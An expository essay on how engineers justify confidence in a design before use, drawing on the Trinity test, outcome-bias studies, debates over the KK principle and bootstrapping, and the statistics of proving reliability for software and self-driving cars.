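# Adequate in Fact, Knowable in Advance: How Engineers Justify Confidence Before the Real Test

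## Good enough, and known to be good enough

Engineers usually have to decide whether a bridge, an aircraft or a control program is fit for use before anyone has used it. That decision depends on whether the design will do its job and whether the evidence available beforehand gives good reason to think so. Engineers call work on the second question assurance or validation, and it draws on statistics and the philosophy of evidence. The atomic bombs of 1945 are a convenient first example because one laboratory built two designs in the same months but tested only one at full scale before use.

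### Two bombs and one test

The bombs designed at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico, had to bring fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) together very quickly. Little Boy, the uranium bomb, did this with a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb, used high explosives that had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, a method called implosion.

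The laboratory froze the gun design in February 1945 and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, was confident enough in it to consider a test before combat unnecessary. Its staff had tested every component and run field trials with prototypes. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*, Alan Carr, the laboratory's historian, calls the bomb's success "a mathematical certainty".

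Carr's phrase is a strong one to use after the event. The laboratory also had no uranium to spare for a trial, which helps explain why there was no test but is not evidence that the bomb would work. And the confidence covered less than the phrase suggests, because the designers were sure that the bomb would go off but much less sure how large the explosion would be. In May 1945 the committee that chose the targets planned fuses for a Little Boy explosion of either 5,000 or 15,000 tons of TNT, since, according to Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945), nobody could predict the size accurately. In late July Groves (1945), the general in charge of the whole project, wrote in *Plan of Operations* that he expected more than 10,000 tons and perhaps as much as 30,000.

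Nobody had even that much confidence in implosion. By late 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the laboratory saw no alternative to a test, because the method was too far from any existing practice and no one would risk a first trial over enemy territory. Experiments on parts of the device did not settle the matter. One trial explosion without nuclear material gave magnetic readings which suggested that the bomb would fail. The physicist Hans Bethe worked on them through the night and, according to the encyclopedia article *Trinity (nuclear test)*, reported that they were also consistent with a perfect explosion, so they could not be used to predict whether the bomb would work. Another physicist, Frederick Reines, felt after Bethe's pre-test briefing that "we didn't know anything".

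The scientists ran a betting pool on the yield, the energy the explosion would release. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reputedly picked 200 tons, according to Atomic Archive, or 300, according to Science Musings (1992), which cites the historian Richard Rhodes. He also bet $10 that the device would not work at all. George Kistiakowsky, head of the explosives division, trusted his explosives but had no faith in the physicists' yield calculations; he guessed about 1,000 tons, according to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. Bethe picked 8,000 tons and Edward Teller 45,000. Six days before the test, the laboratory's most probable figure was 4,000 tons.

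The device exploded in the desert on 16 July 1945, in the test code-named Trinity. The official yield that year was 18,600 tons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) gives about 21,000 tons from radiochemical analysis, and a re-analysis published in 2021 gives 24,800, plus or minus 2,000. All three figures are well above the 100 to 10,000 tons for which the laboratory had planned the test. The physicist I. I. Rabi won the betting pool on the yield with 18,000 tons, though he had no particular reason to think he would be right. He took that number because the low ones had gone by the time he arrived.

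### Four combinations

The implosion bomb was already good enough on 15 July. The test the next day gave people grounds for saying so without improving the bomb. A design is *adequate in fact* if it will do what is required of it in real use, whether or not anyone can show this beforehand. Its adequacy is *knowable in advance* if the evidence available before use justifies a stated level of confidence that the design is adequate.

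Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make the same distinction for safety-critical software. They write that requirements are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what engineers can demonstrate. The two properties can combine in four ways.

| | Evidence justified confidence | Evidence did not justify confidence |
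|---|---|---|
| **Adequate in fact** | Little Boy | The implosion bomb before Trinity |
| **Not adequate** | London's Millennium Bridge | Thin Man |

Little Boy belongs in its current cell only for the claim that it would explode. A claim about its yield to within, say, 20% would put it one cell to the right.

Thin Man, an earlier design, was a gun-type plutonium bomb. British scientists had already raised doubts about plutonium, and test results then showed that the design was unworkable, according to RealClearHistory's *The Thicket's Prodigy* (2022). Plutonium is more prone than uranium to pre-detonation, a chain reaction that starts too early. The evidence correctly showed that the design was inadequate, and nobody used it.

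The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowd. Its engineers had checked it against the design codes of the day, which covered the up-and-down force of footsteps but had no rule for walkers who fall into step with a sideways sway. A few published reports had described similar swaying elsewhere, so one can argue about how well justified the engineers' confidence was. But any standard of evidence short of certainty will sometimes let an inadequate design through, even when it is applied properly.

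### Claim and confidence

Justification is a matter of degree, so a safety statement has two parts. The *claim* is the level of safety or performance that someone asserts, and the *confidence* is how sure the evidence makes us of it. Littlewood and Strigini treat the two as a pair, and each means little without the other.

A week after Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote a memorandum about the first plutonium bomb meant for combat. He put the chance of a less than optimal explosion at about 12%, of less than 5,000 tons at about 6%, and of less than 1,000 tons at about 2%. He was therefore about 88% confident of an optimal explosion, 94% confident of at least 5,000 tons, and 98% confident of at least 1,000. The same evidence justified more confidence in a more modest claim. He added that the yield should not fall much below 1,000 tons unless components malfunctioned, but he gave no probability for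 that.

Confidence is distinct from chance variation in the world. In 1946 Oppenheimer told President Truman that bombs of the Nagasaki model had about one chance in fifteen of an ineffective explosion even if every component worked. If so, some bombs of identical build would fizzle however well people understood the design. Bethe's question before Trinity, by contrast, was whether the principle was even right. The answer would be the same for every bomb of the design, and it was uncertain only because people did not know it. Littlewood and Strigini call this kind of uncertainty "epistemic".

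A made-up case shows why the difference matters. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that an emergency shutdown system has a *failure rate* (here, the probability that it fails on one use) of 1 in 1,000. If they are wrong, the rate is 1 in 10. The probability that the system fails the next time someone needs it is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

or about 1 in 92. More than nine tenths of that risk comes from the possibility that the engineers have misjudged the design. Quoting the 1 in 1,000 alone would hide it.

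Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners reject such numbers altogether, because they think it is infeasible to put probabilities on design faults and that trying to do so invites self-delusion. The reply is that critics who want better engineering practices instead of numbers must still argue that those practices lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a claim about frequencies and can be more or less certain. I see no way around this reply, though it does not make any particular number trustworthy.

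### What a good outcome shows

Suppose the commanders of 1945 had dropped the implosion bomb without first testing it at Trinity. It would probably have worked, since a copy of the Trinity device worked at Nagasaki on 9 August. But the decision would still have been a gamble on a principle that the bomb's designers doubted. Whether a decision was justified depends on what the people who made it knew and could have found out at the time, not on how it turned out.

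People accept this in general but find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Subjects rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

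The next three experiments closed off other explanations:

- Outcomes might simply draw attention to the arguments on one side. With 41 subjects and a scale from 30 to −30, the gap was between 3.5 and 5 points, and shifts in attention explained only part of it.
- Subjects might suspect that a doctor knew more than the description gave away. Baron and Hershey therefore gave 40 subjects plain money gambles. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.
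- A death might reflect on the doctor's skill with a knife. Baron and Hershey told 29 subjects that the physician neither performed the operation nor had any further information. The bias persisted, and it spread to predictions of the physician's future competence.

In their fifth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let an imaginary fellow student choose gambles for both of them. In one version, the fellow student drew first from a "mystery deck", with an unknown share of red cards, and then from an ordinary deck. A red card won $20 for each of them. Someone who draws red from the mystery deck should stay with it, because it may be rich in red cards, and someone who draws black should switch. The imaginary student switched either way, and so decided better after losing the first draw than after winning it. The subjects judged the opposite. After two wins, 13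 became more willing to let the student choose and 1 became less willing, while after two losses 3 became more willing and 12 less.

These were small samples of students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, a larger gap than in the original. But most of these participants said that outcomes should count, so their ratings may reflect a considered, if mistaken, view. Only 44 said that outcomes should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after success, at 1.71 against 0.96.

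Baron and Hershey still accept outcomes as evidence in two cases. When we do not know what the decision maker knew, a disaster is a reasonable first hint that someone decided badly, which is why governments set up inquiries after accidents. We can also learn from an outcome for the next decision of the same kind, provided there was something to learn, as there is when we draw a card from the mystery deck rather than from a deck that everyone has counted.

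Before the Trinity test, nobody knew how reliable the implosion design was. The explosion largely settled whether the principle worked, and the committee planning the fuses had already noted that it would use the Trinity data for Fat Man. But one success provided very little evidence about how often such bombs would fizzle, because a design that fails one time in three will still pass a single trial two times out of three.

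### The means of knowing in advance

Trinity was a *test*, the most direct means of knowing in advance. A test's value depends on how many trials there are and how closely they match real use. Careful construction, inspection and mathematical proof provide *evidence of faultlessness*. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this evidence supports a *probability of perfection* rather than measuring a failure rate. The probability of perfection is the probability that the system contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. *Service experience* is the record of a design in actual use. A new design has none, so engineers use the records of similar designs, but no similar designs existed in 1945.

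Much of the confidence that Little Boy would work came from calculation. So did the physicists' confidence that Trinity would not ignite the atmosphere, though James Conant, a senior official who was watching, briefly thought that it had. In the National Security Archive's *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, he writes that the flash lasted far longer than he expected and that his first reaction was that something had gone wrong.

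Engineers seldom rely on one kind of evidence. They combine different kinds in a written argument, which in many industries takes the form of a safety case. Littlewood and Strigini examined such combinations for critical software in the early 1990s. They found that mixed evidence supported stronger claims than any single kind, but for some real systems it still fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

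## Why a reliable method may not show that it is reliable

A design can work even when engineers lack evidence that it does. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, examines a similar problem with the methods people use to form beliefs, such as looking, remembering and reading instruments. A method can be reliable even if the person using it cannot show that it is. Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs formed this way count as knowledge, and about whether the person could use the method itself to find out that it is reliable.

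### Reliable processes and reachable reasons

A driver sees that her fuel gauge reads "half full" and believes that the tank is half full. The gauge is accurate, but she has never checked it and has no opinion about its accuracy. *Externalists* hold that she can still know how much fuel she has. In their view, a belief can be knowledge because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no evidence about the process. The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, which Titelbaum describes in *Tell Me You Love Me* as the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process.

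*Internalists* also require the reasons that justify a belief to be "cognitively accessible" to the person who holds it, as *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* puts it. The driver has no such reasons. If her gauge were broken, she would feel just as sure and give the same answer to anyone who asked her why.

Externalists reply that the internalist demand never ends, because if every justified belief needs another justified belief to support it, the second needs a third, and so on. Olsson points out in a guide to the literature that reliabilism avoids this regress because it does not require someone to have a justified belief before she can know something.

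Externalist knowledge corresponds to being adequate in fact, because it depends on how well the process works, just as the implosion bomb's success depended on its physics and not on anyone's opinion of it. Internalist justification corresponds to being knowable in advance, because it depends on evidence that people have. The match is not exact, since an externalist can also ask whether the instruments that supplied the evidence were reliable. But an engineer who signs a certificate needs reasons that she can state and other people can inspect. If externalism is right, she may know that the bridge will stand without having such reasons.

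### Safe belief

A belief can be true by luck. Many epistemologists exclude luck by requiring that knowledge be *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong in holding the belief. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, trace the idea to Ernest Sosa, who proposed it in 1999, and Duncan Pritchard, who used it in 2005 to rule out luck.

The simple definition needs two changes. First, it should count only false beliefs formed on the same *basis*, meaning by the same method. Suppose someone hears a reliable doorbell and believes that there is a visitor. She might easily have heard no bell and believed the same thing because of a housemate's mistake, but that possibility should not count against the belief she actually has. Second, the definition must also count similar beliefs formed in the same way, because some truths could not have been otherwise. Someone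 who correctly guesses the answer to a sum could not have held that belief falsely, since the answer is always the same, but she could easily have guessed a different number.

Safety is an externalist condition. It depends on what would have happened in slightly different circumstances, and a person can meet it without being able to tell.

### Knowing that one knows

The *KK principle*, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, would close this gap for knowledge. Das and Salow defend a weaker form, that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it, even if they have never considered the matter. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the modern logic of knowledge, found versions of the principle in Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Spinoza. The principle also explains why it sounds odd to say "It is raining, but I take no view on whether I know that it is."

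The most influential argument against KK comes from Timothy Williamson's book *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). In Das and Salow's version, Mr Magoo enters a contest to judge the heights of randomly selected trees by eye. He is good at it but not perfect. Whenever he judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. The tree in front of him is 100 inches tall.

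1. Suppose he believes that it is at least 98 inches tall. He could easily have believed the same of a 95-inch tree, and he would have been wrong. His belief is unsafe, so it is not knowledge.
2. The same reasoning excludes every claim above 95 inches. The most he can know is that the tree is at least 95 inches tall.
3. If the tree had been 98 inches tall, the most he could have known is that it was at least 93.
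4. Now suppose he believes, of the actual tree, "I know that it is at least 95 inches tall." He could easily have believed this of a 98-inch tree. It would then have been false, because a 98-inch tree is over 95 inches tall but he would not have known that it was.
5. So his belief that he knows is unsafe. He knows that the tree is at least 95 inches tall, but he is in no position to know that he knows it.

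Magoo needs one margin for error to know the tree's height and a second to know that he knows it. He can have second-order knowledge if he settles for a weaker claim. If the tree were 95 inches tall, he would still know that it was at least 90, so with the 100-inch tree he can know that he knows it is at least 90. On these assumptions, each further level of knowing lowers the height he can claim by another 5 inches. At the third level he can claim "at least 85", and by the twentieth only that the tree is at least 0 inches tall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* makes the general point that each repetition of "knows that she knows" seems to require a better epistemic position. Engineers accept a similar loss when they add a margin to a calculated load.

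Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, gives a version of the argument with an observer who follows out every logical consequence of what she knows, to show that it does not depend on Magoo's poor eyesight or poor logic. She looks from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand. Suppose that she cannot distinguish positions 10 degrees apart or less, and that the hand points to 0 degrees. She knows only that it is within 10 degrees of 0, so for all she knows it is at 8 degrees. But if it were at 8 degrees, then for all she knew it could be at 16, and she would not know that it was within 10 degrees of 0. So although she knows that the hand is within 10 degrees of 0, for all she knows she does not know this.

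Formally, KK holds only if "cannot be told apart from" is transitive, so that if A looks like B and B looks like C, A must look like C. Limited eyesight does not meet this condition. Williamson also shows that the failure occurs in more realistic models, in which the observer may see some parts of the dial better than others, so long as the model as a whole favours no position of the hand.

### The replies of KK's defenders

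Some critics dispute the margin for error itself. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, points out that the argument for it fails when the quantity in question is the same in all nearby cases. Magoo could easily have faced a shorter tree because someone picks the trees at random. But a finished bridge's strength is fixed, and there may be no nearby case in which the same bridge is slightly weaker. The objection narrows the argument considerably, though the argument still applies to the clock and the tree contest.

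Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco treat knowledge as a flow of information. A person's state carries the information that the tank is full if, whenever conditions are normal and she is in that state, the tank is full. That connection is a fixed fact about her state. So in normal conditions, they argue, the state also carries the information that she knows the tank is full, and KK follows. In *Could KK Be OK?* (2014), Greco adds that the standard for "knowing" varies with the context. KK holds within any one context, but it can seem to fail when someone starts considering new ways of being wrong and so moves to a stricter context.

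This argument requires that whenever something is normal, it is normal for it to be normal. Williamson objects that this is not always so. When women had only just gained the vote, it was normal for women to vote, but it was not yet normal for that to be normal. His analysis also shows that, on the simplest version of the theory, a person in abnormal conditions knows nothing, so KK holds only because there is no knowledge for it to apply to. She does not know that conditions are normal, and she does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because for all she can tell they are normal.

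Das and Salow instead argue that one way people find out what they know is by thinking about the world rather than about themselves. A traveller who wonders whether to pack her address book runs through her friends' addresses and concludes that she knows them all. She is using a rule: if something is so, believe that you know it. Someone *follows* the rule when she starts from something she knows, which guarantees that her conclusion is true. If she only believes it, she merely *tries to follow* the rule, and her conclusion may be false.

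Whether the new belief is safe depends on what counts as its basis. If the basis is following the rule, no false belief can share it, so the belief is safe and KK still holds. Das and Salow support this choice with an example of ordinary inference. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that the field contains a sheep or a cow. The sheep had nearly escaped, and if it had, someone would have stopped her from looking and told her, wrongly, that there was a sheep. She would then have drawn the same inference from a falsehood. Surely she still knows that there is a sheep or a cow. So the basis of her conclusion must be "inference from something known", not "inference from something believed", and Das and Salow see no reason to treat the rule about knowing differently.

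Williamson replies that "has the same basis as" is transitive, so Das and Salow have assumed what they needed to prove. In the clock case, the actual belief should be comparable with one formed with the hand 1 degree further round, but not with one formed with the hand 180 degrees further round. A transitive relation can't give both results, because 180 steps of 1 degree lead from the actual position to the opposite one. If beliefs are instead compared by similarity, which is a matter of degree, the argument for KK fails.

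The dispute is open, but its outcome may not matter much to anyone who has to approve a design. Magoo reasons the same way in front of the 98-inch tree as in front of the 100-inch tree, and both times he concludes that he knows. On Das and Salow's account, he knows that he knows in one case and is mistaken in the other, but an inspector who heard his reasoning both times could not tell from it which case was which.

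### A perfect record that proves nothing

Williamson's opponents try to get from knowledge to knowledge of knowledge by reflection. Jonathan Vogel described a more laborious attempt in 2000. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no justification for believing either that it is or that it isn't. She also has no other source of information. In Barnett's version, she cannot see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently.

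On the first day Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full", and because she relies on the gauge, she believes that the tank is full. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the reading was correct. On the second day the gauge reads a quarter full, and she concludes in the same way that this reading was correct. After ten days the gauge has a flawless record, and she infers that it is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*.

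Reliabilists have trouble saying where she goes wrong. Her eyesight is reliable and so is the gauge, so both of her beliefs each day pass their test. Combining two beliefs is sound logic, and generalising from a good record is normally respectable. Yet Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the reason:

odds that the gauge is reliable, after the record = odds before × (probability of the record if it is reliable ÷ probability of the record if it is faulty).

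Roxanne checks each gauge reading only against itself, so she was certain to get ten matches out of ten whether or not the gauge worked. The matches therefore don't change the odds that it works. The magnetic readings before Trinity had a similar weakness, since Bethe found them consistent with both a failure and a perfect explosion.

Titelbaum calls an inquiry like Roxanne's a "no-lose investigation", one that can support a conclusion but could never have undermined it. He argues that no good theory of knowledge should permit such investigations. He thinks philosophers can exclude them without falling into scepticism only by giving up either externalism or *closure*, the principle that people can know the obvious consequences of what they know. Barnett thinks Roxanne's error comes earlier, on the first day, because a person may not rely on a questionable source about anything, including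 the source's own reliability. This is hard for an externalist to accept, because it means that Roxanne never knew how much fuel she had. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) proposes a smaller change, which keeps reliabilism and modestly restricts the kind of reasoning that Roxanne used.

### Easy knowledge and circular arguments

Stewart Cohen found that this problem can arise in less than ten days. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) retells his example. Cohen's son wants a red table, but in the furniture shop he worries that the one in front of them may be white under red lights. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. The last step is valid, but his son was asking whether they could trust how the table looks, and Cohen's argument assumes that they can.

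Cohen's *problem of easy knowledge* is a dilemma. Suppose a source can give people knowledge only if they already know that it is reliable. Then they could never gain knowledge by sight, because they would have to learn that sight is reliable partly by looking. Suppose instead that people can gain knowledge from a source without knowing that it is reliable, which *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup, 2012) calls "basic knowledge". Then Cohen's answer to his son and Roxanne's verdict on her gauge both seem legitimate, and knowledge of reliability is far too easy to get.

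One solution is to distinguish "animal" knowledge, which requires only a reliable response to the world, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires some grasp of why the response is reliable. Cohen uses this distinction in his own solutions. *Easy knowledge* (2005) argues that both forms of the problem can be solved without the distinction and without giving up basic knowledge. The distinction is still useful in engineering, because an assessor wants reflective knowledge.

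An argument is *epistemically circular* if it supports the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston held that nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without such circularity. The simplest argument that perception is reliable appeals to its track record, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* sets it out in steps. My senses indicated that various things were so, and those things were so. My senses were therefore accurate on those occasions, and they are probably accurate in general. The argument is circular because I can check that those things were so only by using my senses.

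Alston thought such arguments had some value. Someone who argues that her senses are reliable relies on them in practice, but she does not list their reliability as a premise. If her senses are in fact reliable, her premises are justified, and the argument can justify its conclusion. That condition limits what she has gained, because a fortune-teller could argue the same way for her crystal ball, checking its past pronouncements by consulting it again, and would find the argument just as convincing.

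Alston therefore fell back on the practical defence that it is rational for people to keep using their present ways of forming beliefs because they have no real alternative. In *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Perceiving God*, Turri denies that it is rational to suppose a practice is reliable just because it is rational to use it. Sosa appealed instead to coherence, the way our beliefs about our senses fit with everything else we believe. *Circularity and Stability* argues that neither defence gives us a view of our sources of belief from outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no reply is completely satisfactory.

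### Checking against something else

Sense perception as a whole is an extreme case, because we have nothing else to check it against. A fuel gauge is much easier to check, since Roxanne can put a dipstick in the tank.

Suppose she starts with even odds that the gauge is reliable. A reliable gauge will agree with the dipstick every time, and a faulty one will agree by luck one time in four. After three agreements the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and she can be about 98% confident in the gauge. The three readings justify this confidence because any of them could have disagreed with the dipstick, whereas her ten days of bootstrapping could not have produced a disagreement.

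The figure depends on assumptions that she may have to defend. The dipstick must be accurate, and each time a faulty gauge agrees with it, the agreement must be an independent coincidence. A needle stuck at "half" would pass all three checks if she always checked with the tank half full. A second electronic gauge would be a poor check if both gauges took their readings from the same float. The result applies only to conditions like those of the checks. Alston similarly defined reliability in terms of the situations people normally encounter, not every possible one.

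Williamson argues against KK, but he still recommends this kind of checking to philosophers. He thinks they should use several different methods, because agreement between methods gives a conclusion firmer support and disagreement is a sign that something has gone wrong. His argument against KK does not count against this practice, because Roxanne needs a justified level of confidence in her gauge, and she can have that without also knowing that she knows, knowing that she knows that, and so on.

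Even Magoo can know that he knows some things. He can have four levels of knowledge that the 100-inch tree is at least 80 inches tall before his margins run out, and few decisions need more than two.

Roxanne can ask how she knows the dipstick is accurate. She can check it against a ruler, but she reads the ruler with her eyes, which is where Alston's problem arises. Still, she never much doubted her eyes, and the dipstick has reduced her doubt about the gauge.

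## How much a run of successful tests can prove

One successful test could not show how often an implosion bomb would fizzle, but more tests would have helped. If a design fails with probability p on each use, and the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For example, a bomb that fails one time in three has less than a 5% chance of passing eight trials in a row.

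### Three divided by the failure rate

Engineers often ask for 95% confidence. They get it from a clean record so long that a system with failure rate p or worse would produce one at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it must act), testers need 2,995 successes and no failures. At the same confidence, Trinity's single success supported only the claim that the bomb would fail less than 95% of the time. Supporting Oppenheimer's later figure of one ineffective explosion in fifteen would have required 44 successful explosions in a row.

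The same rule works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of trials. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) start from a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one in a billion hours. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Showing by test that a system meets the requirement would take about 3 billion failure-free hours.

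| Claim | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 693 demands | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| At most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 79,000 years | 340,000 years | 530,000 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

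Most systems that only just meet the requirement will also fail this test, even though they are adequate. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has only a 5% chance of getting through the 2,995 demands without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the one the test is meant to support.

### The chance of surviving the next hour

"95% confidence" here means that a bad system would seldom have passed the test, not that this particular system has a 95% probability of being good. To calculate a probability about the system itself, an assessor needs a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and can then revise it with Bayes' theorem. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives the probability that the system will fail in the next s hours, which is what people care about.

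Their simplest version runs as follows.

1. Before the test, treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible. This is a *uniform prior*.
2. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). After t hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to that number. Scaled so that the total is 1, it is t·e^(−λt).
3. The system survives another s hours with probability e^(−λs). Averaging this over all the rates, weighted by their plausibility, gives

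∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s).

If s equals t, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000, one chance in 11 of running for another 10,000, and about one in 1,000 of running for another million. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, engineers must first observe a billion. The uniform prior also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t, so the two approaches agree in this case.

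Littlewood and Strigini concede that the uniform prior is unrealistic, since few people think a working program is as likely to fail 100 times an hour as once a year. They therefore give a more general formula, in which the chance of surviving another s hours is

((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a,

where a and b describe the assessor's prior. When a is 1, b works like b hours of failure-free running that the assessor has already seen. They then suppose that a system needs an even chance of surviving a million hours (about 114 years) and that testers can afford only 1,000. An assessor with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 is satisfied after the test. But before it she already gave the system a 45.8% chance, so the test added about four percentage points. Another assessor, with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, started at 49.9%.

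Those two examples favor the argument. With b = 1 and a slightly above 0.1, an assessor starts at 25% and the same test takes her to 50%, which is a respectable contribution. But she has to start out believing that an untested program has a one in four chance of running for over a century without a failure, and she needs a reason to believe that.

The developer's record might supply one. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessor began with no view about the method, the chance that its next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave one chance in 12 that the next system falls short. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a system that flies the aircraft electronically, and they know of no way to measure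 the answer. (None of these priors allows for a program with no faults at all. That possibility, the probability of perfection, needs evidence of a different kind.)

### Debugging and duplication

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways engineers might avoid such long tests. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. They began with *black-box* testing, in which engineers feed a system inputs and check its outputs without looking inside. A system that just met the target would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, which they thought was about as many as budgets usually allow, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

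Testers usually repair each fault as it appears, and a *reliability growth model* extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how good the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini think these models work well for modest targets. In their example, a command and control system's estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. That improvement of less than four times took almost twelve times as much total testing, because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

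Butler and Finelli estimated how long testing would take to bring software to their reliability target. They used six small programs from an earlier experiment. One failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. Its improvement was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and when they extended that line, it reached the target after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are generous, since nobody knows whether the lines stay straight that far beyond the data.

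The remaining hope was redundancy, which engineers use to build very reliable hardware from several copies of ordinary parts. A similar approach for software is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the system take a majority vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, at least two of the three versions fail together about 3 times in 10¹² executions, so a system that runs once a second fails about once in 100 million hours. Engineers could measure each version's failure rate with a few million test runs and calculate the system's rate from that.

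The argument then depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that if they don't, the same three versions could have a failure rate anywhere from zero to about one in 100 hours. The best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult, so if one team's program gets an input wrong, another team's is more likely to get it wrong too.

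Better teams might do better, but a test that could confirm this would have to be as long as the test it was meant to replace. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded that the versions fail independently would then estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 failures in 10 billion hours, which is over 300 times too optimistic.

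One practical response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to provide the remaining protection, but the 30,000 failure-free tests needed to support that claim about the software are feasible.

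### Miles without a driver

Cars are a more familiar case. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by the death rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when the report came out, but self-driving cars have since covered the full distance.

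That is the figure for a perfect record, and Kalra and Paddock also worked out two harder cases.

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
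| Rate below human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

If self-driving cars were only 5% better than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

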